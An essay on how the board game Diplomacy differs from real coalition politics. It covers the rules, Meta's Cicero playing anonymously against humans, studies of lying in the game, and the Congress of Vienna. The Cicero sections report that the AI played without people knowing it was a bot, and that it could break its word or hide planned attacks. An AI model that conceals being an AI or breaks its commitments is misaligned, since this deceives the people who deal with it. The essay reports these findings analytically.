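# How the board game Diplomacy differs from real coalition politics, and what its results show about strategic ability

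## How Diplomacy works and which of its features are in question

Diplomacy is a strategy board game about alliance and betrayal among the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Allan Calhamer finished the first version in 1954 and paid for a run of 500 sets himself in 1959, after the major companies had turned it down. Seven players each run one country, called a power. They negotiate in private before every turn, and their promises are not binding. People have played it face to face, by post, by email and on websites. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have tried to write programs that play it well.

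Much of the interest in those programs comes from what they might show about the world outside the game. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) describes DeepMind's use of the game as "an analog to real-world negotiation". DARPA, the research agency of the US military, has funded Diplomacy projects "to inform and improve key elements of the diplomatic process", as quoted in *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023). Results such as Meta's program Cicero outscoring people online in 2022, or one language model beating six others, are evidence of real strategic ability to the extent that the game resembles the coalitions that states, firms and parties form.

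### The rules

The board is a map of European provinces and the seas around them. In the current rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), 34 of the provinces are supply centres, and a power may keep one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre it controls. Russia starts with four centres and the other six powers with three each, which leaves 12 unowned. All units have the same strength, and no province can hold more than one. The players draw lots for their countries, which is the only luck in the game.

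A game year has a spring turn and an autumn turn. Each turn begins with talks, in which players meet in twos and threes, bargain, spread rumours and try to overhear each other. They may say whatever they like. Players then secretly write an order for each of their units, and everyone reveals their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. After each autumn turn the players recount the centres, and those who have gained centres may build new units while those who have lost them must remove some.

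A player who controls 18 centres, one more than half, wins outright, which is called a solo. The surviving players can also agree to a draw, which they share equally, so a power with one centre gets as much as a power with fifteen. About half of all games end in a draw. Richard Sharp writes in *The Game of Diplomacy* (1978) that two of the most important facts about the game are that every player faces six others and that nobody can reach 18 centres by brute force "or even by unaided subtlety". Players therefore need help from others, mostly in the form of support orders.

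Suppose France has an army in Burgundy and orders it to attack Munich, where Germany has ordered its own army to hold. The attack fails because each side has a strength of 1. But if Italy has an army in Tyrolia, which also borders Munich, and orders it to support the French move, the attack has a strength of 2 against 1 and succeeds. The German army has to retreat, or leave the board if it has nowhere to go. If the French army is still in Munich at the end of the autumn turn, France gains Munich as a supply centre.

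Italy gains nothing on the map from this, and its supporting unit cannot move that turn. In return, France might support an Italian move elsewhere on the same turn, if it has a unit in the right place. Otherwise Italy has only France's promise to help on a later turn.

Suppose that Italy promises the support but writes a different order. The army in Tyrolia might hold, and the French attack fails at 1 against 1. It might support the German army instead, and the attack fails at 1 against 2. Or it might move to Munich itself, where the French and Italian armies would block each other and leave the German army in place. France learns which order Italy wrote only when the players reveal their orders, too late to change its own. Italy also takes a risk by giving support, because a support order has to match the move exactly. If France sends its army elsewhere, the Italian army has wasted its turn.

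The plan can also fail when Italy keeps its promise. If an Austrian army in Vienna attacks Tyrolia, the attack cuts the Italian support even if Tyrolia holds, and France does not get Munich. France can still see that Italy gave the promised order, because all orders, unlike the players' intentions, become public once the turn is over. The other five players see Italy's order too, although they may not know what Italy had promised.

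### What Calhamer meant to model

Calhamer, in *The Invention of Diplomacy* (1974), traced the idea for the game to a *Life* magazine article he read as the Second World War was ending. The article was about the Congress of Vienna, the settlement after the Napoleonic wars, and the century of diplomacy that followed. Its argument was that several great powers of about equal strength offer the best guarantee of peace, because whenever one turns aggressive the rest can unite and make it back down. Calhamer took no position on whether this would work in the real world, but he thought it might make a good parlour game.

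Calhamer's first attempt, with one friend, failed because there was no third party. He then found an idea in the card game Hearts, which he noticed went best when everyone else combined against the leader. Some players never understood this, but he saw that somebody might persuade them if players could negotiate. He later studied at Harvard under the historian Sidney Fay, whose book on the origins of the First World War describes the secret arrangements that two or three governments at a time made with each other. Calhamer found these almost as brief and pointed as the deals people make during a game. In *A Dozen Years of "Diplomacy"* (1966), he added that Fay had impressed on him how much depended on personal contact, individual blunders and alternatives that nobody chose.

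So Diplomacy models a balance of power among near equals, in which a handful of individuals make short, secret, informal deals. The countries are nearly equal partly because Calhamer later adjusted the map to bring them closer in strength.

The freedom to lie, for which the game is best known, "came up almost incidentally". Calhamer thought it the most realistic rule for international affairs and by far the most workable, because a duty to honour alliances would have brought contract law into the game. He heard that a group in California tried binding alliances, and that the players spent the whole game arguing over whether someone had broken one and put much effort into tricking each other into agreements they had not meant to make.

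In 1958 Calhamer went to work at a research laboratory that was interested in Diplomacy as a research tool, but nothing came of the plan. He was also wary of setting a version in the present, because people might accept "simple and unrealistic conclusions" uncritically. He thought the 1914 setting could probably teach something about the present day, but readers would have to work out how the lesson applied, and that effort guards against hasty conclusions. Anyone who cites a Diplomacy score as evidence about AI likewise has to work out how it applies outside the game.

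In *Adapting the DIPLOMACY Board Game Concept for 21st Century International Relations Teaching*, Mattlin (2018) grants that the game may describe the secret diplomacy of the years before 1914 fairly well, but calls its relation to today's more institutionalised diplomacy "tenuous, at best". He thinks it comes closest to offensive realism, John Mearsheimer's theory that great powers look for every chance to gain power over one another. That theory is a minority position among scholars of international relations. Success at Diplomacy might therefore show skill suited to the world Mearsheimer describes rather than general political skill.

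### Features that come from the rules

Six of the features in question come from Calhamer's design: the rules stay fixed, the game has an enforced end, no agreement is binding, nobody has an outside option, the payoffs are constant-sum, and each player has a single will and a known goal. Anonymity, short horizons and tight limits on talk depend mostly on where and how people play.

Players cannot negotiate during a game over what counts as a supply centre, who gets a seat or how many centres win. These rules change between editions. *The 1971 Rulebook*, a note on one such revision, records that the winner was originally the first player with a majority of the pieces on the board, and that the new edition required 18 supply centres instead. Fixed rules appeal to AI researchers. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which tests language models on the game, lists well-defined rules and victory conditions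 among the game's advantages because they permit objective scoring.

Early players took more liberties and had to settle which ones the rules allowed. At Calhamer's laboratory, some kept a piece on the board that they weren't entitled to, a trick known as the Flying Dutchman. Others took a rival's written orders from under the board and left another paper in their place. The group treated the first trick as legal until someone noticed it. A victim of the second who found out too late had to leave every unit in place for the turn. By 1966 such tricks had mostly died out, and software that collects and resolves the orders makes them impossible.

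Diplomacy also has a fixed ending, which comes when a player holds 18 centres after an autumn turn. In *Objectives Other Than Winning* (1974), Calhamer defended the number on the assumption that a player with 18 units could generally go on to conquer the whole board against a disunited 16. Critics had pointed to positions in which the other players could hold out, but he thought the objection negligible because such positions are rare and a game needs some hard and fast criterion. That is a good reason in game design, but a state that controlled just over half of Europe would still have to deal with the states in the other half.

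Agreements in Diplomacy are not binding, because no third party or mechanism enforces them as a court enforces a contract. Game theorists call such negotiation cheap talk, meaning that players give up nothing to send a message and are not bound by what they say. Cheap talk can still alter how often players cooperate in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) cites research by Sally from 1995 showing this effect. Orders, unlike messages, require a power to give something up. Italy gives up a move to support France, and a power that builds a fleet rather than an army has committed itself to a certain kind of war. Calhamer thought a country's mix of armies and fleets revealed a great deal about its intentions, and so about whether to trust it.

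An outside option is what an actor gets by leaving a negotiation and dealing elsewhere or staying out. Diplomacy players have many outside options within the game, since France can turn to Austria if Italy asks too much, but they have none off the board. A power cannot trade with an eighth country or sit the war out in safety. If a player leaves, the rulebook treats that power's government as having collapsed, so its units hold their positions without supporting each other and it gets no new ones. Being able to walk away is enough to let someone refuse a bad offer, and Diplomacy gives its players little practice in judging when to walk away.

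A game is constant-sum when one side's gain always equals what the others lose. Diplomacy fits this definition if a solo win is worth one point and a draw splits one point equally among the survivors, since the total is always one. In a four-way draw, each survivor gets 1/4. If three of them eliminate the fourth before drawing, each gets 1/3, and their three gains of 1/12 equal the 1/4 that the fourth player lost. The total score stays fixed even though the 12 unowned centres let every player grow early in the game.

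*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) describes the game as zero-sum and also as one in which players must form coalitions. A zero-sum game with two players would leave nothing to negotiate about, but with seven, any two can gain together at the expense of a third. No coalition in Diplomacy can leave all seven players better off, whereas a trade agreement or a ceasefire might benefit everyone involved.

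The last of these features is that a single player controls each power. The player who makes a promise also writes the orders, and has no cabinet, party or board of directors to persuade. Mattlin wanted to include this internal bargaining, so he assigned two students to each power. Each team then had to settle its own "domestic politics" before dealing with other powers. Some pairs worked well together, while friction between others showed in their play.

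Players also know, at least roughly, what the others want. Calhamer noted that the rulebook recognised only two objectives, the win and the draw, but that some players and rating systems also gave credit for a "strong second". He described a postal game that stood at 17, 11 and 6 centres. The player with 11 could have secured second place by giving the leader the one centre needed to win, but cared only for a win or a draw. The player with 6 would have been content with second place but could not get it, because any attack on the player with 11 would have let the leader win. The two joined forces and eventually forced a three-way draw. If the player with 11 had preferred second place to a three-way draw, the leader would have won. Credit for second place also gives the leader something to offer, and the payoffs may no longer be constant-sum.

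### Features that come from the format

Leagues, teachers and experimenters decide more than the scoring. The table compares two editions of the rulebook with three ways people have run the game. The older edition is Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008). *Where's the Diplomacy in Diplomacy?* (Arnold, 2014) reports on an introductory university course in international relations. In *AI Diplomacy* (2025), the online publication Every staged a series of games between language models.

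| Setting | How the game ends | Room for talk | Who runs a power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizards of the Coast, 2008 rules | 18 centres, or an agreed draw | 30 minutes before the first turn, 15 before each later one | One person |
| Renegade Game Studios, 2023 rules | The same, or most centres at a preset turn or hour | The same | One person |
| Arnold's course | Most centres on a date the teacher picks | Two weeks for the whole game | A group of students |
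| Mattlin's course | A win, a draw, or a signed agreement on the final ranking | A week between sessions | Two students |
| Every's games | 18 centres | Up to five messages per model in each negotiation phase | One language model |

The written rules therefore place some limit on talk, but they don't cap the number of messages, and negotiating for a week is different from negotiating for fifteen minutes. Researchers also study a version without communication, called no-press, as well as full-press Diplomacy, which allows free negotiation. Even in full-press games, players discuss a narrow range of topics. According to *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), most messages concern past and coming turns, alliances, or news about third parties, and all of it refers to a "constrained world with well-defined states and dynamics".

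Tournament organisers, above all in Europe, have long set a final year so that everyone can play in every round, and the 2023 edition of the rules now offers a turn limit or a time limit as a regular way to finish. Either limit changes the horizon, meaning how much future interaction the actors expect and whether they know when it ends. Sharp put the end of an average game at about autumn 1910, or some 20 turns, but without a limit no player can be sure in advance which turn will be the last. With a limit, players know well in advance when the game will end, and that a promise about what happens afterwards is worthless.

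Arnold watched this happen. By the last class of the two weeks, most alliances were falling apart and the students were "competing to betray one another". He blames the deadline and thinks a longer game might have given the students more reason to build a reputation. He had no results from a longer game to compare, so this remains a teacher's impression, though it is what we would expect from the reasoning about horizons.

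An actor's reputation is what others believe about it from its past conduct, and whether it outlasts a single game depends on whether the players can recognise each other. The rulebook is written for seven people in a room. At a club or on the tournament circuit, a player who betrays an ally in one game may have to negotiate with the same person in the next. A website that hides players' names removes that concern, and also lets an experimenter enter an AI player. *It Takes Two to Negotiate* (2023) notes that the human participants in Cicero's 40 online games did not know an AI was playing.

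## Cicero against anonymous human players in 2022

Cicero was the first program to play full-press Diplomacy at the level of strong human players. Meta's AI research group entered it in an online league in August 2022 and published the results that November. Players in the league were anonymous and had five minutes to talk before each turn. Both conditions probably helped Cicero, but they don't fully account for its score.

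Cicero's developers already knew from no-press Diplomacy that a program cannot master the game just by playing against itself. In a two-player zero-sum game such as chess, enough self-play can lead to a strategy that no opponent beats on average. With seven players, a program may instead settle into habits that work only with copies of itself. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained this way that was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly against several people at once, because it did not behave as human allies expect.

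### How Cicero planned and wrote

Meta took a language model trained on internet text and trained it further on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on the website webDiplomacy. A model that only imitated those messages would have negotiated no better than the people who wrote them, so the researchers tied its messages to a plan. The plan, which they called an intent, consisted of the orders Cicero would give and the orders it would try to get from the player receiving the message. If the plan had Cicero moving to Bulgaria with Italy's support, the language model would generate a message asking Italy for that support.

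A separate planning engine supplied the plan. It first predicted what the other six players would do, on the assumption that each of them wants a good result but also tends to play as people usually do. In symbols, player *i* chooses a policy π, which is a set of probabilities over possible orders, so as to maximise

U = u(π) − λ · D(π, τ)

Here u is the value the player can expect from the policy π. The policy τ is what a model of human play predicts for that player, given the board and the conversation so far, and D measures how far π departs from τ. The larger λ is, the more closely Cicero's predictions follow what people normally do after such a conversation, rather than what would serve their interests. A promise changes the prediction through τ, but it has less effect if the player would gain a lot by breaking it. Cicero had no separate lie detector during play. After predicting the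 other players' moves, it chose the best orders for itself, using a smaller λ that left it freer to depart from human habit.

In one position in the paper, Cicero, playing France, had offered England a truce, and its moves depended on which of three replies England gave. When England agreed to leave the English Channel if France withdrew a fleet, Cicero estimated an 85% chance that England would leave, and withdrew the fleet. When England said it could not trust France, Cicero estimated about a 90% chance that England would attack, and used the fleet to attack Edinburgh. When England offered to leave only if French armies gave up Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept the armies in place, because moving them would have left it too exposed.

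Draft messages then had to pass several filters. A set of 16 classifiers screened for nonsense and rejected about half of drafts in live games. Another filter removed messages that did not fit the plan, and a third removed those likely to make the planned orders less successful, for instance by telling a player which of their provinces Cicero was about to attack.

Each message reflected the orders Cicero meant to give at that moment, so it was not designed to lie deliberately about its own moves. But Cicero revised its plan every time it sent or received a message and played the last version, so it could still break its word. It could also keep quiet about an attack.

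### The league

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in a "blitz" league on webDiplomacy, where a game takes less than two hours. Games ended after game year 1908, which allowed at most 16 rounds of talks before movement turns. If nobody had won outright by then, each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of their supply centre count. If five players finished with 12, 10, 6, 4 and 2 centres, the leader would get 144 out of 300, or 48%, and the last player about 1%. In an agreed draw under the traditional rules, each of the five would get 20%.

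Cicero's average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants within the league.

Cicero scored 1.8 times an even share, which is 14.3% in a seven-player game. "More than double the human average" is also correct but slightly flattering. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so every point Cicero took also lowered the average of the other six. The only regular player who ranked above it averaged 35% over 11 games. Cicero's result was strong and covered a fair number of games, but its level of play was not out of human reach.

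### Hidden names and the price of betrayal

Players could not see each other's usernames during a game. webDiplomacy tells its users that the site takes part in AI research, but Meta disclosed Cicero's part in these games only after the study. Meta wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and expected people to treat a known bot differently. In one of its earlier no-press experiments, several people said they had tried to identify the bot so they could attack it. In the league, one player mentioned a suspicion about one of Cicero's accounts in a chat after the game, but the suspicion went no further.

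Anonymity can also determine whether a player benefits from betrayal. Suppose the person playing France gains 10 percentage points in this game by betraying another player, but the victim then refuses to cooperate with that person again, lowering their score by 4 points in each later game they share. Over three such games the betrayer loses 12 points, for a net loss of 2. If the victim can't recognise the betrayer, the betrayer keeps the full 10-point gain, however often the two meet.

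The scores published by Bakhtin and colleagues show that 45 of the 82 opponents in Cicero's league played it more than once. The 18 who played it at least five times filled more than half of the human seats, and two people faced it 11 times each. If names had been visible, these regulars would have known after a few games how far they could rely on Cicero's promises. They would also have known that it tended to win, which in Diplomacy gives the others good reason to combine against a player.

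For both reasons, the league score probably overstates how well Cicero would have done among people who could recognise it. However, Cicero was largely honest, and an honest player with a visible name can earn trust that carries over into the next game. But Cicero considered its messages only in terms of the current turn's orders, and did not model how they might affect a relationship later in the same game or in another one. Bachrach and Kramár suggest that AI players may need repeated games or a reputation system to keep cooperation going. Because the league was anonymous, it offers no evidence of how Cicero would have performed with either.

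The consequences of betrayal depend on a group's norms as well as on whether players' names are visible. Scott Alexander (2010), in *Diplomacy as a Game Theory Laboratory*, describes games among people who often play together. After Turkey betrayed him in one of them, he threw the game to Turkey's biggest rival, partly out of anger and partly so that people would hesitate to betray him next time. In another, he won after he and a friend kept an alliance they had sworn inside a medieval role-playing game they both belonged to, where breaking an oath would have meant losing their land and titles.

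One commenter, who had played a few dozen games in college, replied that an enforceable side deal was cheating and that carrying a grudge into the next game seemed wrong. Players in *LessWrong Diplomacy Game 2015*, an online discussion, also disagreed about carrying grudges between games. One argued that revenge makes sense for anyone who expects to play many games. Another thought that experienced players would be more likely to stop inviting anyone who sought it. A betrayer might therefore face heavy retaliation in one club and hardly any in another, where the avenger would be excluded instead.

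### What states pay for breaking alliances

States cannot hide their names, so breaking a promise should hurt them later, but how much is in dispute. Scholars first looked for the effects of reputation in crises and found little. Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, attributed part of this to selection, because states choose which confrontations to enter and the crises that happen are therefore not a fair sample. He studied alliances instead, since a treaty is a public statement of what a state will do, which others can later compare with what it did. He found that a record of violations made new alliances less likely while the same leader was in office, and that reputation also affected whether states got into disputes.

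Crescenzi, Kathman and colleagues (2012) reached a similar result with a different measure in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation*. They scored states on their alliance histories, using treaty data from 1816 to 2000, and found that a reputation for keeping agreements raised a state's chance of joining later ones.

Kimball and Alatassi (2009), in *Previous commitments & future promises*, disputed Gibler's finding. They examined 60 states whose earlier alliances had ended before 1950. Of the 18 that had violated an alliance, 17 later formed new alliances, compared with 31 of the 42 that had not. They argue that other states forgive some violations, especially when a government lacks the military means or the support at home to keep its word.

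The count shows that breaking an alliance seldom prevents a state from ever joining another. But it is weak evidence against Gibler, who estimated whether violations make new alliances less likely during a leader's tenure. Kimball and Alatassi counted any alliance in the following half-century, a period over which governments change. A state that joins many alliances also has more chances to break one and to find another.

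Later researchers mostly ask when a violation matters. In *How International Reputation Matters*, LeVeck and Narang (2017) argue that a violation is informative only if it helps separate reliable partners from unreliable ones. If almost any government would have broken the treaty in the same circumstances, the breach reveals little about the one that did. In *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, they start from the fact that states keep allying with unreliable partners, and ask what else changes when states do this.

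An ally's unreliability may weaken the terms of an alliance. Leppo, in *Crafting Commitment*, surveyed South Korean citizens and found that an unreliable ally reduced their trust in the agreement and made them want less military integration. Andrew Blandford argues in a law journal that breaking security commitments has also led rivals to arm and other states to ally against the violator. States honour about 75% of their alliance commitments in war, according to *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), so a breach is unusual enough for others to notice.

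A known betrayer in international politics can usually still find partners, but probably on worse terms. In Cicero's league, a betrayer started the next game on the same terms as everyone else. A score from such a league is therefore least reliable as a guide to politics when the player won by betrayal, and somewhat more reliable for a mostly honest player like Cicero.

### Five minutes of private text

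Players had five minutes to negotiate with six others, an average of 50 seconds each. They sent each other short private messages, which left out much of what negotiators use elsewhere.

Players had almost no evidence to offer one another. If France warned Germany that Italy was about to attack, it could copy out a message from Italy, but Germany had no way to tell a real message from an invented one. A government might support such a warning with satellite photographs. Players around a table also notice who has gone off to talk to whom and sometimes overhear them, whereas a private online chat stays secret unless one of the two players reveals it. No one could act as a neutral intermediary, because everyone who could have carried an offer between France and Germany was competing with them.

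The league's talks also had no equivalent of a public treaty that took months to draft. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, in *Careful Commitments*, argue that democratic leaders face serious consequences for breaking commitments and therefore take care to sign agreements they expect to keep, which may be limited or flexible. Officials preparing such agreements have to imagine how circumstances might change, consult the army and the legislature, and fix the wording, whereas a blitz player only has time to agree on one or two moves.

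Short talks also leave little time for getting to know an ally. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* found that in human games on webDiplomacy, players who did more to build rapport tended to gain more supply centres in the same game year, with a correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.24 for discussing moves. These modest correlations suggest that small talk can help, though players who are doing well may simply have more people to talk to.

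Mistakes can also be harder to notice when turns are short. In one test game, Cicero, playing Austria, suggested that the researcher playing Italy move to Venice, then objected to the move. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that such errors did not give Cicero away in the league because people were in a hurry and make similar errors themselves.

### Persuasion and lies

Cicero's high score in the league seems to have come more from good tactics than from good negotiation. It scored twice as much as the human players but coordinated less. Bakhtin and colleagues counted how often a player gave or received support for a move that the other player then made. This happened 2.6 times per game for Cicero and 3.5 times for the humans. Cicero's draft orders from before each round of talks would have produced 2.1, so talking did help it coordinate.

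*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) tested this more directly in 24 games with ten-minute turns. Two to four people played in each game, Cicero filled the other seats, and everyone knew that there were bots. Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. They won 20.

To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned orders before the talks, and took Cicero's from its planning engine. An attempt succeeded if a player dropped the original plan and gave an order that someone had suggested. People persuaded other people in 21.1% of attempts, and Cicero persuaded people in 10.9%. Part of this gap may come from distrust of bots, which people were good at identifying by the end of a game. Cicero may have been more persuasive in the anonymous league.

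People suspected Cicero of lying far more than the evidence warranted. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Yet software that compared promises with orders found broken commitments in only 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. The figures for broken commitments are rough because only about half of the cases the software flagged were real.

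People also lied more to Cicero. They marked 273 of their messages to it as lies, compared with 45 of their messages to other people. The paper reports these counts as 3.7% and 0.6%, dividing both by all the messages people sent. As shares of the messages sent to each kind of player, they are about 5.3% and 2.0%, a smaller but still clear difference. A bot that people can recognise is thus told more lies, and Cicero's hidden identity probably spared it some in 2022.

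Even so, most messages in Diplomacy are truthful. For *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) collected 17,289 messages from 12 games between people, many of them experienced, who had to mark each message as true or deceptive before sending it. The games could last a month, and some messages ran to paragraphs. Players marked under 5% of their messages as lies. The overall share was about 4% in the ten-minute games, so the much shorter time limit does not seem to have changed it much, although the two studies defined and recorded lies a little differently.

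But a few lies can decide a game, so the share of lies in a game is a poor measure of how much deception matters. In one of the 12 games, Italy had grown so strong that the four other survivors joined forces against it. Italy told each of them separately that it would accept a five-way draw. They believed it, and Italy then eliminated Austria. In another exchange, Italy claimed in a message to Germany to have "a reputation in this hobby for being sincere". Italy's player marked the message as a lie, but Germany's player marked it as true.

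How much Cicero's messages contributed to its results is harder to determine. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* found that the most useful form of communication added 0.2 supply centres, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, while playing France rather than Russia added 2.8. But when Bakhtin and colleagues put one Cicero against six programs that imitated human players, its average score was 32.0% with messages and 13.7% without. The imitators were easy to exploit because they responded more to the number of friendly messages than to their content. People are presumably easier to sway with messages than Cicero and harder to sway than the imitators, but neither study tested a silent Cicero against people.

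Cicero and its human opponents had the same five minutes to negotiate, and all played under hidden names. The league was fair in that sense, and conditions that made the game easier for everyone can't explain its result. But if people are better at persuasion and Cicero is better at tactics, the short time limit helped Cicero, and its score overstates how well it would do in longer negotiations.

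Cicero could also write to all six opponents at once, because Meta gave it a separate machine for each conversation, while a person has to type one message at a time. In the ten-minute games, each copy of Cicero sent about 205 messages per game and each person about 107, although the people also had to label every message, which slowed them down. Time pressure also limited Cicero. It needed 10 to 30 seconds to write a message and, to save time, used its planning engine only for the current turn, so it too might have benefited from more time. Bakhtin and colleagues nevertheless expected longer negotiations to be harder for Cicero, because people then discuss more detailed and complicated plans.

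## The Congress of Vienna, where the rules and the seats at the table were negotiated

Cicero and its opponents could bargain over orders, but not over who was playing or how the game worked. At the Congress of Vienna, which redrew the map of Europe after Napoleon's defeat, governments had to bargain over both. The peace treaty of May 1814 called for a congress but did not specify who could take part, what it would decide or how. The settlement reached at the congress gave Calhamer his idea for Diplomacy.

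### The plan of the four victors

Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia had beaten Napoleon together and meant to divide the conquered territory themselves. Webster traces their preparations through British diplomatic papers in *The Congress of Vienna, 1814-1815*. He wrote the book for the Foreign Office in eleven weeks in 1918, with another peace conference approaching. He gives the British minister much of the credit for what went well.

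On 22 September 1814, the day before the French delegation arrived, the Four signed a protocol agreeing to settle the territorial questions among themselves, then inform France and Spain, and only then the whole congress. They had first considered having all the delegates meet and appoint a committee. But Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, saw that this would immediately raise questions on which the Four had no common position, such as which states could "sit and deliberate" and which could only petition. Prussia proposed announcing that six states, the Four plus France and Spain, would direct the congress. Castlereagh thought the smaller states would probably accept direction by the six if nobody humiliated them by announcing it.

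France's foreign minister, Talleyrand, had little to bargain with. Les Amis de Talleyrand's *La délégation française au congrès de Vienne* points out that France did not come to Vienna as a defeated enemy, because it had already made peace, but that others could still treat it as a pariah. On 30 September the Four invited him and the Spanish delegate, Labrador, to hear what they had decided. Their document called the Four "Allies", and Talleyrand, by his own account, asked whom they were still fighting. He refused to consider the document. That evening he argued in a formal note that only the eight states that had signed the peace treaty could prepare the congress, which would then have to approve their role. His proposal added Portugal and Sweden to the six powers at the meeting. Les Amis de Talleyrand quote Friedrich von Gentz, the secretary of the congress, who complained that Talleyrand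 and Labrador had torn up the Four's plans and scolded them for two hours.

Smaller states wanted a full congress because they would otherwise learn their fate from others. Talleyrand let the quarrel become known, and a group of small German states met to support him. He then proposed a rule for which rulers could send delegates. He framed it as a general principle about recognised sovereignty, but it would have admitted the King of Saxony, whose country Prussia wanted, and excluded Joachim Murat, Napoleon's brother-in-law, whom France wanted to remove from the throne of Naples. According to the Revue Politique et Parlementaire, Talleyrand and his aide La Besnardière had largely invented the principles of public law they appealed to. Talleyrand's instructions also confined Italian states to Italian questions and German states to German ones.

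The Four accepted the committee of eight but postponed the opening of the congress to November and then indefinitely, and the full congress never met. They went on discussing the main territorial questions in private, without Talleyrand. Webster's account gives Talleyrand's procedural campaign a smaller part than does the legend that he talked his way into the inner circle. The campaign kept the Four from getting formal recognition of their control and made him someone they had to deal with, but he joined the real negotiations only in January, after the Four had fallen out.

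### Poland and Saxony

The Four fell out over two territories. The Russian army held the Duchy of Warsaw, which Napoleon had created from Polish lands that Prussia and Austria had taken in the previous century. Tsar Alexander I wanted to turn it into a Polish kingdom with himself as king. Prussia would lose most of its Polish territory and wanted all of Saxony in return. Austria did not want Russia in Cracow and Prussia in Dresden, both close to its borders. Britain wanted neither territory, but Castlereagh needed a strong Prussia because he hoped to build up the centre of Europe against France and Russia.

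Castlereagh's first plan was to unite Austria, Prussia and Britain against Alexander, with Saxony as Prussia's reward. In October he persuaded the Austrian foreign minister, Metternich, and the Prussian chancellor, Hardenberg, to agree. The plan collapsed within weeks. Alexander denounced both ministers in front of their monarchs during a visit to Budapest, and the King of Prussia gave way at once, although Hardenberg wanted to hold firm. Metternich then withdrew the offer of Saxony. Hardenberg retaliated by showing Alexander the confidential letters Metternich had written to him.

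By the end of December, Russia and Prussia opposed Austria and Britain. Castlereagh and Metternich demanded that Talleyrand join the conference of the Four. Prussia objected on formal grounds, but everyone understood that if France had a seat, Prussia would not get all of Saxony. Hardenberg said Prussia would regard a refusal to recognise its rights in Saxony as equivalent to a declaration of war.

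Castlereagh replied by drafting a secret treaty, which he, Metternich and Talleyrand signed on 3 January 1815. It was a defensive alliance that provided for war with Prussia if Prussia attacked, and it held France to the frontiers agreed in the peace treaty. Castlereagh had no authority for this. In November the cabinet had instructed him not to involve Britain in war over anything being discussed in Vienna. But a courier from London took ten to twelve days to reach him, so ministers had little control over him. They ratified the treaty when it arrived.

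The threat worked within days. Hardenberg told Castlereagh privately that he would yield. Alexander had heard rumours of the treaty and asked Castlereagh about it directly, and the answer probably left him in little doubt that it existed. France then joined the Four in a Committee of Five, which first met on 12 January. Once he had a seat, Talleyrand stopped talking about the rights of small states.

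Castlereagh next had to restrain his own side. Austria felt safe behind the treaty and tried to keep Prussia out of the fortresses of Torgau and Erfurt, but Castlereagh refused to risk peace over "two or three hundred thousand subjects more or less". Prussia insisted on Leipzig and gave it up only after he persuaded Alexander to hand over the Polish fortress of Thorn. He also made Hanover and Holland reduce their claims so that Prussia could have more land in the west. By 6 February the main terms were settled. Prussia received about two-fifths of Saxony, with some 850,000 inhabitants, as well as Westphalia and most of the left bank of the Rhine. Most of the Duchy of Warsaw became a kingdom under Alexander, and Cracow became a free city.

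### Counting people to trade land

The delegates needed a common measure for such exchanges and were already quarrelling over how many people lived in the disputed territories. At Castlereagh's suggestion, they set up a Statistical Committee on 24 December, which reported on 19 January. Many of the territories had never had a systematic census, and the Prussian statistician Hoffmann did most of the work from largely unofficial sources. His results mostly confirmed Prussia's figures. For the Duchy of Warsaw, the committee averaged two rival estimates.

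Castlereagh and Metternich had wanted the committee to consider each province's wealth as well as its population, but Prussia successfully opposed this. Talleyrand protested that the committee was counting an inhabitant of Poland as equal to one of Saxony or the Rhineland, which were much richer. Under a pure headcount, Prussia could give up 100,000 people in a poor Polish district, receive 100,000 in a rich German one, and treat the exchange as equal.

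The congress looks most like Diplomacy here. A supply centre supports one unit wherever it is, just as each inhabitant counted as one in the committee's tables. But the rulebook sets the value of a supply centre, whereas the delegates in Vienna had to negotiate their unit of account, and Prussia gained from the one they chose. Population was also easier to divide than supply centres. Two-fifths of Saxony's could go to Prussia and three-fifths to its king, but two Diplomacy players who both want Munich cannot split it. They can still reach a cruder compromise by trading it for something else or taking turns holding it.

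### What a Diplomacy player would recognise

Anyone who plays the game would otherwise recognize the politics of that winter. Castlereagh balanced against whichever state seemed most threatening, first Russia and then Prussia, and turned on Austria when it asked for too much. The alliances also shifted quickly. In October, Prussia was Britain's intended partner against Russia, and France was outside the talks. By early January, Britain had a secret treaty with France against Prussia.

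France's rise shows how valuable a third party is to two evenly matched sides. When two powers are level in Diplomacy, a single support order from a third can decide the fight, so both sides will seek it. France had much the same army in September as in January, but the Four could no longer ignore it once they had split two against two.

Talleyrand's terms included Murat's removal from Naples as well as the seat. Castlereagh and Metternich agreed to abandon Murat, even though Austria had guaranteed his throne by treaty a year earlier. After Napoleon returned from exile, Murat attacked Austria and lost his kingdom, which partly hid the betrayal.

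The game even matches Vienna fairly well on enforcement. Castlereagh proposed that the great powers jointly guarantee the settlement by force, but the plan fell through. The final treaty allowed any state harmed by a breach to go to war, as other treaties did, but obliged no other state to help. The ability to judge when to change sides, and what a wavering neighbour's help is worth, would have been useful in Vienna. Strong results in full-press Diplomacy are reasonable evidence of that ability.

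### Winning by changing the question

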